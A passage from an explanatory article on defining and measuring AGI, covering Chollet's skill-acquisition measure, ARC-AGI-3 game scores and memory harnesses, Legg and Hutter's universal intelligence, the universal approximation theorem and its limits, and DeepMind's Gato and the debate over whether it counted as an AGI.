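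Many humans can complete the task "learn enough Finnish in a year to work in Helsinki", so a system that can do *any* task a human can must be able to complete it too. Morris and colleagues similarly count learning a new skill among the tasks that their scale should cover. Read strictly, the immediate-skill definition therefore already requires the ability to learn, whereas the learning definition requires very little immediate skill. The immediate-skill definition stops requiring learning mainly when it allows gaps in ability or counts only tasks short enough to need no learning.

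### Chollet's measure

Chollet's alternative to counting skills is to measure how efficiently a system acquires them. In his plain-English version, intelligence is the rate at which a learner turns what it knew at the start and what it has experienced since into new skills, at valuable tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation. His formula has four main ingredients for each task:

- *Value* is how much it matters to reach an adequate level of skill at the task.
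- *Priors* are how much of the solution the system contained before it began practicing.
- *Experience* is how much relevant information, new to the system, it receives during practice.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how much of the solution neither the starting system nor the training examples supply.

Generalization difficulty, priors and experience are each fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task adequately. For each task, the formula multiplies the value by the generalization difficulty and divides by the sum of priors and experience. It averages the result over the system's possible courses of training, counting failed ones as zero, and then over all the tasks in the chosen range.

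Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, so a test of skill alone could not distinguish them. The task has a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both systems have priors of 0.2. One needs 0.3 units of experience, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other needs 0.8 units, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

There is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task, so researchers have to use approximations. Chollet's formula also gives a strange result for built-in skills. A system that could do all 1,000 jobs from the start would have nothing left to work out, so its generalization difficulty, and therefore its score, would be about zero, even though it could do every job. The formula measures something that matters for generality, but it doesn't measure what a system can do.

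Chollet says that he is offering a useful definition of intelligence, not the one true definition. Similarly, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one way intelligence shows itself.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This version of the learning definition requires that the system need no more practice than a person does. The foundation's tests are meant to show how far AI is from meeting it. The first, from 2019, used puzzles in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. AI models eventually became good at these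 puzzles and at a harder set from 2025, but the foundation suspects that they had practiced on huge numbers of similar ones. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the puzzles' number code for colors in its reasoning, although nobody had given it the code.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, of which 110 are private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on knowledge that people seem to have from infancy, such as that objects persist and bump into each other.

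The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it plays a game. For each level, the foundation divides the human baseline by the number of actions the AI took and squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and the testers stop it there to save money. Time spent thinking does not count as an action. Harder levels carry more weight, and an AI that does slightly better than the baseline earns a small bonus that can offset lower scores on other levels.

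The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test center in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. So when the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people can solve each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

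AI models did very badly at first. The best score at launch was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models, and by July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% under one set-up and 99.9% under another on the same 55 private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

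The difference came mostly from memory. A model plays through a *harness*, a program that sends it each screen and passes its moves back to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness keeps Astra's earlier private reasoning and condenses the record when it becomes too long. OpenAI had described the problem in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

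Memory seems to have mattered more for Astra than how much it reasoned. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers told it to do. With the other harness, its score never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none".

ARC Prize now reports both scores and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard harness. But the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next, so 99.9% is the fairer score to compare with theirs. The second harness also contains no hints about the games, unlike those that researchers write with particular games in mind. One of those raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Even 62.7% is probably better than the average tester would score, because OpenAI based its estimate of 48% for that average on the public games,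 and the private ones are harder for people.

Astra scored 98.6% in a run with the second harness. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. By ARC Prize's measure of learning efficiency, Astra is better than a typical successful human at games neither has seen before.

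This efficiency is in actions only. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The score also doesn't adjust for what Astra learned in training, which may have included a lot of practice on other games and puzzles. Chollet's formula would count whatever helped from that training as priors. Human testers have years of experience too, so it's hard to say what a fair adjustment would be.

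ARC Prize does not consider Astra an AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes, so a perfect score is evidence of learning within minutes, not over the months or years that most skilled jobs require.

### Learning a job and remembering it

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) proposes a test that is closer to real work. The AI gets a computer with a web browser and video-call software, as a remote worker would. A judge designs an experience lasting several days, such as training as a call center operator and then taking calls while receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

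The test deals with several of the problems above. The judge provides the training, so the developers can't keep adding more until the system succeeds, and the length of the test limits the time. The developers also can't prepare for the specific job, because the judge doesn't reveal it in advance. The test measures whether the AI can do the work, which is what employers care about.

But a pass would not show whether the AI had learned the job or already knew it. If the judge picked one of the 1,000 imaginary jobs at random, A would have a 90% chance of passing without learning anything. With ten jobs picked independently, its chance of passing every time would fall to about 35%. Inventing a new job would isolate learning better. B might fail because it started without knowing the job, and a few days are not enough for anyone to learn most skilled jobs.

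Longer training requires a system to retain what it has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of ten for long-term memory storage, which they define as the ability to "stably acquire, consolidate, and store new information from recent experiences". This ability includes remembering events, stories and exact sequences. It also includes things any new employee has to do, such as continuing to apply a correction without being reminded, or carrying out a procedure learned earlier when someone mentions its name.

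Despite the zero, GPT-5 could learn a new procedure from instructions within a conversation, but its weights stayed the same, so it lost the procedure when the conversation ended. A brilliant person with that kind of memory could still never become a surgeon, because they would lose each day's training. Saved notes help, as they did for Astra within a single game, though ten years of surgical practice would be hard to write down and consult during an operation. Further training could put the experience into the network's weights, but if engineers have to choose the lessons and run the training, much of the learning ability belongs to them.

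## Describing every human task as a mapping from senses to movements

If being able to do a task includes being able to learn it, building an artificial general intelligence can look easy. People make coffee, drive buses and write wills by taking in sights, sounds and touches and moving their muscles in response. A neural network also turns input into output. Engineers could connect cameras, microphones and touch sensors to a network's inputs, and motors and a loudspeaker to its outputs, and it would seem to have all it needs to learn any human task. The following is a reconstruction of the argument, not a quotation from any one author:

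1. An AGI is a system able to do any task a human can.
2. Seen from outside, every human task turns sensory input into motor output.
3. A neural network can take in that kind of input and produce that kind of output.
4. A system can be "able" to do a task without having the skill now.

Therefore, a neural agent with human senses as its input and human movements as its output is an AGI.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) attribute a shorter version of this argument to their opponents: if intelligent behavior is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can represent it. They reject the inference and believe that AGI is mathematically impossible.

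Premise 1 is the plain definition, and premise 4 is reasonable because we say people can do many things they would first have to learn. Premise 2 is roughly right if "sensory input" includes past input as well as present input. The argument fails at premise 3 because "can" has several meanings, and the premise is obviously true only under the weakest one.

### Why the past matters

Suppose a visitor wants to make coffee in a strange kitchen. It has two closed cupboards and a machine with a full water tank.

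| Step | What the visitor sees | What the visitor does | What the visitor has to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two closed cupboards and the machine | Opens the left cupboard | Nothing about this kitchen |
| 2 | Plates | Closes the left cupboard | The aim is to find coffee |
| 3 | Two closed cupboards and the machine | Opens the right cupboard | The left one holds plates |
| 4 | A bag of ground coffee | Puts some in the machine, then closes the lid and the cupboard | Where the machine is |
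| 5 | Two closed cupboards and the machine | Presses the button | The coffee is already in the machine |

The view is the same at steps 1, 3 and 5, but the right action is different each time. An agent that always responded to the same view in the same way would open and close the left cupboard forever.

The formal definition of a policy therefore uses the whole history. If *o*₁ is the first observation, *a*₁ the first action and so on, the history at step *t* is *o*₁*a*₁*o*₂*a*₂…*o*ₜ. The policy, π, gives the probability of each next action after that history, written π(*a*ₜ | *o*₁*a*₁*o*₂*a*₂…*o*ₜ). At step 1, a visitor who doesn't know where the coffee is might open either cupboard with probability 0.5. At step 3, the probability of opening the left one again should be close to zero.

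A complete history would begin at birth, because the visitor recognizes a coffee machine from experiences years before entering the kitchen. Described this way, a newborn and the surgeon she becomes follow the same policy, and they act differently because the surgeon has a longer history. Learning is then part of the policy rather than a change to it. The same description fits a neural agent, however it learns.

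Premise 2 still needs a small correction. Majumdar defines a task as an environment and a measure of success that applies to the whole history. Here the task is the kitchen and the standard for success, perhaps a drinkable cup of coffee and no broken plates, and a policy is one way of doing it. A policy that opened the right cupboard first would also have worked, but most policies would produce no coffee. A few things people can do, such as donating blood or silently counting to a hundred, hardly fit the description, but it is hard to imagine anyone refusing to call a machine AGI because of them.

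### Scoring a policy

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe agents in the same way. Their agents also receive a reward with each observation, a number indicating how good the current situation is. They define an agent's universal intelligence, Υ, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*.

- π is the agent's policy.
- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history.
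- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.

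Suppose *E* contained only two games, a simple one with a complexity of 3 bits and a complicated one of 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/1,024. A modest learner that earned 0.8 in the simple game and nothing in the complicated one would score 0.1. A specialist that earned nothing in the simple game and a perfect 1 in the complicated one would score about 0.001. This is why Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score below a very basic learning program.

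One of their examples shows how little the inputs and outputs contribute. An agent repeatedly chooses "up" or "down", sees nothing, and gets a reward whenever its choice differs from its previous one. An agent that alternates collects all the reward, one that chooses at random collects half on average, and one that always chooses "up" gets none, although all three have the same inputs and outputs. An agent that keeps statistics only on which action pays off after each observation can't learn to alternate, because the observation is always blank. It would also have to keep track of its previous action.

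The formula does not restrict an agent's sensors or motors, so having human-like ones does not in itself raise the agent's score. Legg and Hutter rank an agent that acts at random below all others except those that try to do badly.

Their measure depends on *K*, which nobody can calculate exactly for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the preference for simplicity that justifies the weights. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the idealized computer that runs it. Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, points out that a suitable choice of computer can make any agent optimal. Legg and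 Hutter admit that the choice can change how agents rank, but expect it to make little difference to highly intelligent machines.

A more serious problem for the plain definition is that the environments have no particular connection with human tasks. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very high, because so much of the brain is specialized for processing information from human senses. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, suggests one could restrict the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". That would bring the measure much closer to "any task a human can", while still scoring what an agent achieves.

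### Four things a network might be able to do

"A neural network can turn sensory input into motor output" could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it means for making coffee | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The network accepts camera images and returns motor commands | Connecting the equipment |
| Existence | Some setting of the weights would make the coffee | A mathematical proof, under certain conditions |
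| Training | A training procedure would eventually reach such a setting | A successful training run or a proof about the procedure |
| Realistic training | The procedure would reach it with a realistic amount of practice, data and help | Success within stated limits |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, similarly separates what a network can represent from whether training finds it and whether the result carries over to new cases.

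It is easy to give a network the right input and output formats, but that isn't enough for AGI. A camera image of 640 by 480 pixels, with three color values each, is a list of 921,600 numbers. A one-layer network with about 28 million weights could turn that list into commands for a robot's 30 motors. If the weights were random, it would still turn every image into 30 commands, but the robot's arms would just twitch.

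The interface does affect what a network can do. Bennett argues that success depends jointly on the software, the hardware it runs on and the environment, including the people who judge the result, so no claim about success can rest on the software alone. For example, swapping two of the robot's motor cables could make it fail at making coffee, even though every weight in the network stays the same. A good interface makes a skill possible, but someone or something still has to produce it.

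### The universal approximation theorem

The best support for the existence claim is the universal approximation theorem. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a version of it, as George Cybenko did independently at about the same time. It concerns networks of the form

*g*(*x*) = *c*₁σ(*w*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + … + *c*ₙσ(*w*ₙ·*x* + *b*ₙ).

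Here *x* is the list of inputs, and the *w*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s are the weights. Each of the *n* terms is a "hidden unit", and σ is a fixed curve, such as an S-shaped one that rises from 0 to 1. The theorem applies to any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any margin of error, however small, it guarantees that some number of units and some setting of the weights will keep *g* within that margin of *f* for every input in the set.

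*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) explains why this works. With a large enough weight, an S-shaped curve becomes almost a vertical step. Subtracting one step from another that starts slightly earlier leaves a narrow bump. A row of bumps with the right heights can follow any continuous curve, and narrower bumps follow it more closely.

A policy for making coffee can meet the theorem's conditions, with some adjustments. Camera and touch readings stay within fixed limits, so the inputs are bounded. The right action sometimes changes abruptly, as when a traffic light turns red, but Hornik and colleagues extended their result to functions with such jumps, provided large errors are acceptable on a small fraction of inputs. People also don't always act the same way in the same situation, so the network can output the probability of each action, which is a fixed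 function of the history even if the action is not.

The growing history is harder to handle because the theorem assumes a fixed number of inputs. Ten minutes in the kitchen at ten images a second produces 6,000 images. One solution is to build the network for the longest history the task could require. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved a similar theorem for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their theorem applies to continuous functions of sequences with a fixed length and bounded values, and the network must also receive each item's position in the sequence. The theorem limits the average error but not the largest error.

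Neither theorem guarantees a network of reasonable size. Hornik and colleagues left open how many units a given accuracy requires. One step in the proof by Yun and colleagues divides the range of each input number into small intervals. This step uses attention layers, which combine information from different positions, and the number of layers grows exponentially with how many numbers each position holds. With ten numbers at each position and ten intervals for each number, this step alone uses ten billion and one layers. Real transformers use far fewer, presumably because the functions people want them to compute are much more regular than the worst case the proof must cover.

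A transformer with a fixed number of layers also performs only a fixed number of sequential steps before each output. Halverson notes that some problems need more steps than this, and that the network can get past this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. These notes become part of its history, in the sense used above.

If an agent could only meet a finite number of histories, it would be almost trivial to prove that a suitable network exists. Hornik and colleagues show that a network with one hidden unit for each input in a finite list can match any function on that list exactly, so the network is little more than a lookup table. It would be absurdly large, but the claim is only that such a network exists, whatever its size.

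### Whether there is a stable function to find

Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections to using the theorem in an argument for AGI. The theorem does not show that training will find the right weights. It covers fixed functions on closed and bounded sets, while living things and their surroundings keep changing in open-ended ways. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt for human intelligence.

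Their doubt rests on non-ergodic processes, in which an individual's average over time can differ from the average across many individuals. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, but a player who wins half the rounds loses 10% every two rounds. After 100 rounds, a typical player who began with $100 has about 52 cents, while the average over all possible outcomes is about $13,150. If human life resembles this process, data about the past or about other people may be a poor guide to the future.

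The gamble follows a simple, fixed rule that a network could learn easily. This shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn, though Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are not so simple. The definition of a policy also answers part of their objection. Tax rates change every year, but "look up this year's rates and apply them" can remain a good policy for decades, because the new rates are part of the history the policy responds to.

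Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion suggests a firmer denial of the existence claim than they make. They accept that the theorem shows "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". They answer the argument that a computer could in principle simulate a brain by saying that nobody could obtain the necessary equations or measure the starting state of some 10^26 particles. They say they are not claiming that a complex system is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. Their main objection, that nobody can find the right model, concerns training.

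The objection is also about copying a brain, which the plain definition does not require. The coffee-making robot needs a policy that works, even if no particular person would have made the coffee that way.

### From existence to learning

Suppose that making coffee takes 20 decisions with four options each, that only one sequence works, and that the robot gets a reward only at the end. A robot that chose at random would succeed about once in 4^20 (1.1 trillion) attempts. At one minute per attempt, a success would take about two million years on average. Trial and error would eventually succeed, so the training claim is true in this case, but it would take too long for the realistic training claim to be true.

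In practice, engineers reduce the number of attempts a robot needs by demonstrating the task, rewarding partial progress such as finding the coffee, or starting with a network that has already learned about kitchens from videos. Each method gives the robot extra information, which would count toward any stated limit on data and help.

Mathematical results about training are weaker than those about existence. According to *Barron Approximation and locally optimal weight densities for shallow neural networks* (2026), approximation theorems usually don't include a training method. Early proofs about gradient descent, the standard training procedure, mostly covered simplified cases, such as very wide networks that behave almost like linear models during training. These proofs could not match the accuracy that approximation theory shows is possible. Later work has shown that networks can do better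 than these simplified versions. Without a complete proof, nobody can get from the existence claim to the training claim by mathematics alone. This gap isn't evidence that training fails, and Halverson observes that experiments in this field are far ahead of theory.

Hornik and colleagues wrote in 1989 that if a network fails at some application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and output. They also cited White's work on networks that approach the right function as the number of training examples grows without limit, provided that the number of units grows at a suitable rate, but no human or artificial learner has unlimited examples.

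Because its training examples are limited, the network also has to handle situations they don't include. A robot that has practiced in 1,000 American kitchens may encounter one with a stovetop coffee pot instead of a coffee machine. Landgrebe and Smith emphasize that standard machine learning theory assumes later situations come from the same distribution as the training data. Without that assumption, excellent results in training don't guarantee good performance in new situations.

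Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no machine will ever cope with the open-ended situations that people handle. That goes too far, because people also learn from a limited past and still manage. Landgrebe and Smith dismiss high test scores largely because test questions leak into training data, but this explanation is less convincing for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the private ARC-AGI-3 games. That score is some evidence against their conclusion, and it supports the realistic training claim, though only for a narrow range of tasks.

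Genewein and colleagues are much more hopeful about current methods than Landgrebe and Smith. They think that training large networks on huge amounts of data could go quite far toward general intelligence, "assuming sufficient model expressivity and powerful enough optimizers". These two conditions roughly match the existence claim and the training claim, respectively. They still see practical limits in today's models, including in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. In 2025, Bennett considered the main bottleneck to be the amount of data and energy that systems need.

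### What the argument would need

Premise 4 lets a system qualify before it has learned a task. The conclusion therefore requires that the system would learn the task within some limit. An adequate version of premise 3 would be:

*For every human task, this network and its training procedure would reach the reference human's level within stated limits on practice, data, time and outside help.*

With this premise the argument is valid if premise 4 has the same limits and the robot's body can physically do the task. The candidate for AGI is now the network together with its training procedure. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about universal intelligence. The theoretical agent with the highest possible score is a learning algorithm, so they think the fair comparison is with a language model's design and training method, not with a trained model.

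The premise must also hold for a single system, since each task might require a different setting of the network's weights. In theory, one setting could perform them all if the network received an instruction such as "make coffee" or "drive the bus" as part of its input, because the universal approximation theorem would cover the combined function. In practice, training a network on a new task can damage its performance on earlier ones, so an agent might be able to learn either skill without ever having both at once.

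Nobody can check such a premise for every human task. Evaluators could test a sample of undisclosed tasks, as Ng proposes for jobs. A high success rate would be good evidence about similar tasks but weaker evidence about very different ones. Inspecting the cameras and motors would show only which tasks were worth trying.

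## Gato, a single network given many kinds of input and output

In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a neural network that took in text, images, joint positions and button presses, and produced text, button presses and joint torques (turning forces). Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) report in *A Generalist Agent* that Gato could play Atari video games, caption photographs, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, all with one set of weights. They knew of no earlier transformer trained on hundreds of vision, language and control tasks at once. Except that it could not hear, Gato was an early attempt at the neural agent that the sensorimotor argument describes.

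### Turning senses and movements into tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, so Reed and colleagues had to convert every kind of data into one sequence. They used four rules:

- *Text*: a standard program cuts text into words and parts of words, each with a number from 0 to 31,999.
- *Images*: each image becomes a grid of patches, 16 pixels by 16, which the network reads from left to right and top to bottom. Patches don't get a number from a list. A small image-processing network turns each one directly into the 2,048 numbers that the transformer uses to represent a token.
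- *Button presses*: each button has a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
- *Continuous values*, such as joint angles and torques: a formula squeezes sensor readings into the range from −1 to 1. The program then cuts that range into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

The formula for squeezing a sensor reading *x* is

*F*(*x*) = sgn(*x*) × log(100|*x*| + 1) / log(100 × 256 + 1),

where sgn(*x*) is 1 for positive readings and −1 for negative ones. Suppose a joint sensor reads 2.0.

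1. Squeezing gives log(201) / log(25,601) = 0.5225.
2. There are 512 bins for each unit of length, so the value falls at (0.5225 + 1) × 512 = 779.5, which is in bin 779, counting from zero.
3. Adding 32,000 gives token 32,779.

All readings between about 1.98 and 2.02 get the same token, so Gato cannot distinguish them. The logarithm makes the bins much narrower near zero, where each covers about 0.0002.

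To produce a movement, the program reverses these steps but skips the squeezing, because torques in Gato's tasks already lie between −1 and 1. If Gato outputs token 32,768, the program subtracts 32,000, converts bin 768 to a torque of about 0.5, and sends that to the motor.

The tokens have no fixed meaning. Token 32,779 might be an elbow angle on one robot and a speed on another, and token 5 can stand for a piece of text or a button. Gato has to infer the meaning from the rest of the sequence, which lists each moment's observations, then a separator, then the actions.

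### Training by imitation

Engineers trained Gato much as they train a language model, by having it predict the next token in recorded sequences. If the tokens are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the training procedure tries to minimize

−Σ *m*ₗ log *p*(*s*ₗ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₗ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The factor *m*ₗ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for images and sensor readings, so Gato learned to predict what an expert did next, but not what the expert would see next. If the expert pressed "left" and Gato had given that a probability of 0.25, the penalty is 1.39. Raising the probability to 0.5 cuts the penalty to 0.69. In this way, training fits Gato's policy directly to the experts' behavior.

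The experts were mostly AI agents that DeepMind had trained separately for particular tasks. Their training was usually by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and gets rewards for good results. Each Atari expert practiced for 200 million steps. Reed and colleagues recorded 63 million episodes from 596 control tasks, and found it best to keep only those that scored at least 80% of the expert's best sustained score. These recordings made up 85% of the training mix. The rest was text and captioned images, mostly from the web. This material came in eight datasets, which apparently account for the remaining eight of the 604 tasks in DeepMind's announcement. Training took about four days.

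Some tasks look identical at the start. A robot arm facing three blocks might need to stack red on blue or blue on green, and Gato received no label identifying the task. Reed and colleagues therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with an excerpt from another episode of the same task. When they tested Gato on control tasks, they first gave it part of a successful demonstration.

### What Gato could do

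Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and scored it on a scale where 0% is the score of an agent acting at random and 100% is the expert's score. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three quarters.

| Group of tasks | Number | Above 50% of expert score | Above 80% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI: following written instructions in a grid world | 46 | 46 | 43 | 93% |
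| Meta-World: handling objects with a simulated arm | 45 | 44 | 35 | 87% |
| Control Suite: moving simple simulated bodies | 30 | 21 | 18 | 64% |

The count of 604 tasks makes Gato sound broader than it was. In 254 of them, Gato explored levels of a single 3D simulation, DeepMind Lab, where it averaged 91%. Counting DeepMind Lab as one task would give a much smaller total and a lower average.

Gato did worse on Atari games, matching or beating the average human on 23 of 51 and averaging 31% of the experts' scores. A network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44. Learning many kinds of task may have made Gato worse at Atari, or the Atari-only network may have had more training on the games, which made up only about a fifth of Gato's training. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would do better. In conversation, Gato's answers were often superficial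 or wrong.

Using the real robot arm, Gato succeeded in 50.2% of its attempts to stack blocks whose shapes it had not practiced with. An earlier network built only for stacking succeeded in 49%.

Reed and colleagues also chose Gato's size to suit the robot arm, which needs a new command every 0.05 seconds. They used the largest network that could roughly meet that rate, with 1.18 billion weights. To save time, they had it produce all parts of a command simultaneously and shortened its context to 1, presumably a single moment, but it still ran about 0.01 seconds late.

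Elsewhere Gato could take in 1,024 tokens at a time. The stacking robot has two cameras, and each 128 by 128 pixel image is split into 64 patches, so 1,024 tokens would hold at most seven time steps, or about a third of a second. Reed and colleagues added a mechanism that carries over some information from earlier tokens, and found that it helped. Even so, a robot with this memory would probably lose the information about what was in the left cupboard before it opened the right one, and so fail to make the coffee.

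### Teaching Gato new tasks

Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training data to see whether Gato could learn them quickly. They would have preferred to include demonstrations in its input, but a useful demonstration didn't fit into 1,024 tokens. Instead they fine-tuned it, continuing to train its weights on between one and 1,000 demonstrations of the new task.

"A Generalist Agent" compares a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million weights, to three other networks of the same size. One had trained only on similar tasks, one only on text and images, and one had no earlier training.

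| New task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | Training on everything helped most. Text and images alone didn't help. |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Training on everything helped most, by a small margin. Text and images alone made learning worse. |
| Collecting apples in the right order in DeepMind Lab | Training on other DeepMind Lab levels was enough. Text and images alone helped somewhat. |
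| Boxing, an Atari game | The network with no earlier training did best. |

Gato did better at stacking blocks with a robot arm. Its earlier training on this task had only covered stacking red on blue. People spent 2 hours and 45 minutes steering the arm through 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned the full-sized Gato on these and some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. But the new task is very close to the old one, with the same arm and the same kind of blocks.

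A further experiment in simulation suggests that the adaptation came mostly from training on similar tasks. A network trained only on block stacking adapted to new block shapes better overall than one trained on everything. Oliver Sourbut, in *Gato's Generalisation*, concludes from these results that fine-tuning is fast after training on closely related tasks, slow without it, and slower still after training on distracting, unrelated tasks. The results fit this rule, but, as Sourbut also points out, four held-out tasks are too few to establish it in general.

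### The dispute over whether Gato was an AGI

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's creators, tweeted "The game is over!", according to MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model misses what’s actually cool about it*. In the forum discussion of *A Generalist Agent*, one reader asked whether it was fair to call Gato an AGI that wasn't yet superintelligent, and another replied, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI."

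The case for calling Gato an AGI was that one set of weights handled hundreds of tasks, without learning one task ruining its performance on others. The method also seemed easy to extend. To add a task such as driving a forklift or reading X-rays, engineers would turn recordings of it into tokens and train on them. One commenter argued that Gato could therefore learn flexibly in new domains, but admitted that this was "cheating" because the system wasn't learning purely by itself.

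The main objection to Gato rests on that concession, since people or other programs supplied its demonstrations and engineers did the retraining. Critics compared Gato to a disk drive full of separate expert models with a small program that chooses which to run, much like the "Kludge AI" in MIRI's essay. Sourbut similarly considers Gato no more general than the collection of experts it copied.

For Atari, a set of separate networks might be smaller than Gato. Sourbut notes that DeepMind's 2013 Atari networks had roughly a million weights each and learned by playing, without demonstrations. Fifty-one of them, one for each game, would together have less than a tenth as many weights as Gato.

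The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an imitator can sometimes do things that its teacher can't. The BabyAI expert was a program with access to information hidden from an ordinary player, so it would be useless wherever that information was missing. Gato learned from recordings of the expert, apparently without the hidden information, and still averaged 93% of the expert's score. After fine-tuning on 100 or 1,000 demonstrations with new block shapes, Gato also outperformed an expert at stacking.

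Gato's results would fully refute the critics only if Gato learned new tasks faster than the most similar specialist network given the same extra training. Reed and colleagues didn't test this for stacking a blue block on a green one, and in the simulated stacking experiment the narrower network did better.

Defenders also replied that a network can learn from its input without changing its weights, and one commenter expected Gato to do this because its training included many varied tasks. Another answered that Gato's context was too short for it to remember much of what it learned this way. Reed and colleagues' early tests support the second commenter, since in new environments Gato did no better with a demonstration in its input than without one. The defenders' reply applies better to later networks with longer contexts, such as GPT-6 Astra, which learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games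 while its weights stayed the same.

The other reply was about scale. Gato was smaller than GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and one commenter estimated that training it cost about $49,000, compared with over $11 million for PaLM, a 2022 Google language model. Reed and colleagues compared three sizes of network, and the larger ones did better after the same amount of training. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* rejects the idea that only scaling remained. It describes Gato as at best a step toward AGI that could be mistaken for the final one, and at worst an advance toward something else. A skeptic in the forum discussion expected a bigger Gato to keep improving, but argued that it would also need more demonstrations and that most of its intelligence would come from them.

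The skeptic's argument matters if AGI means the ability to learn, because someone has to produce demonstrations for every new task. It matters less if AGI means immediate skill, because a network that could do every human task would meet that definition however it had learned. Gato was far from meeting it, scoring below the average human on 28 of 51 Atari games.

Gato supports part of the sensorimotor argument. It shows that one network can take in very different kinds of sensory input and control very different bodies, and that ordinary training can produce a single set of weights that does hundreds of simple tasks fairly well. But it does little to support the claim that such a network would learn every other human task with a realistic amount of data and help.

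### Moving skills between robot bodies

Since 2022, researchers have collected far more robot data and trained larger networks on it. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that RoboCat, DeepMind's successor to Gato, could adapt to a new task from as few as 100 demonstrations and then record its own attempts for the next round of training. This removes some of the human work that critics of Gato objected to, although people still supply the first demonstrations.

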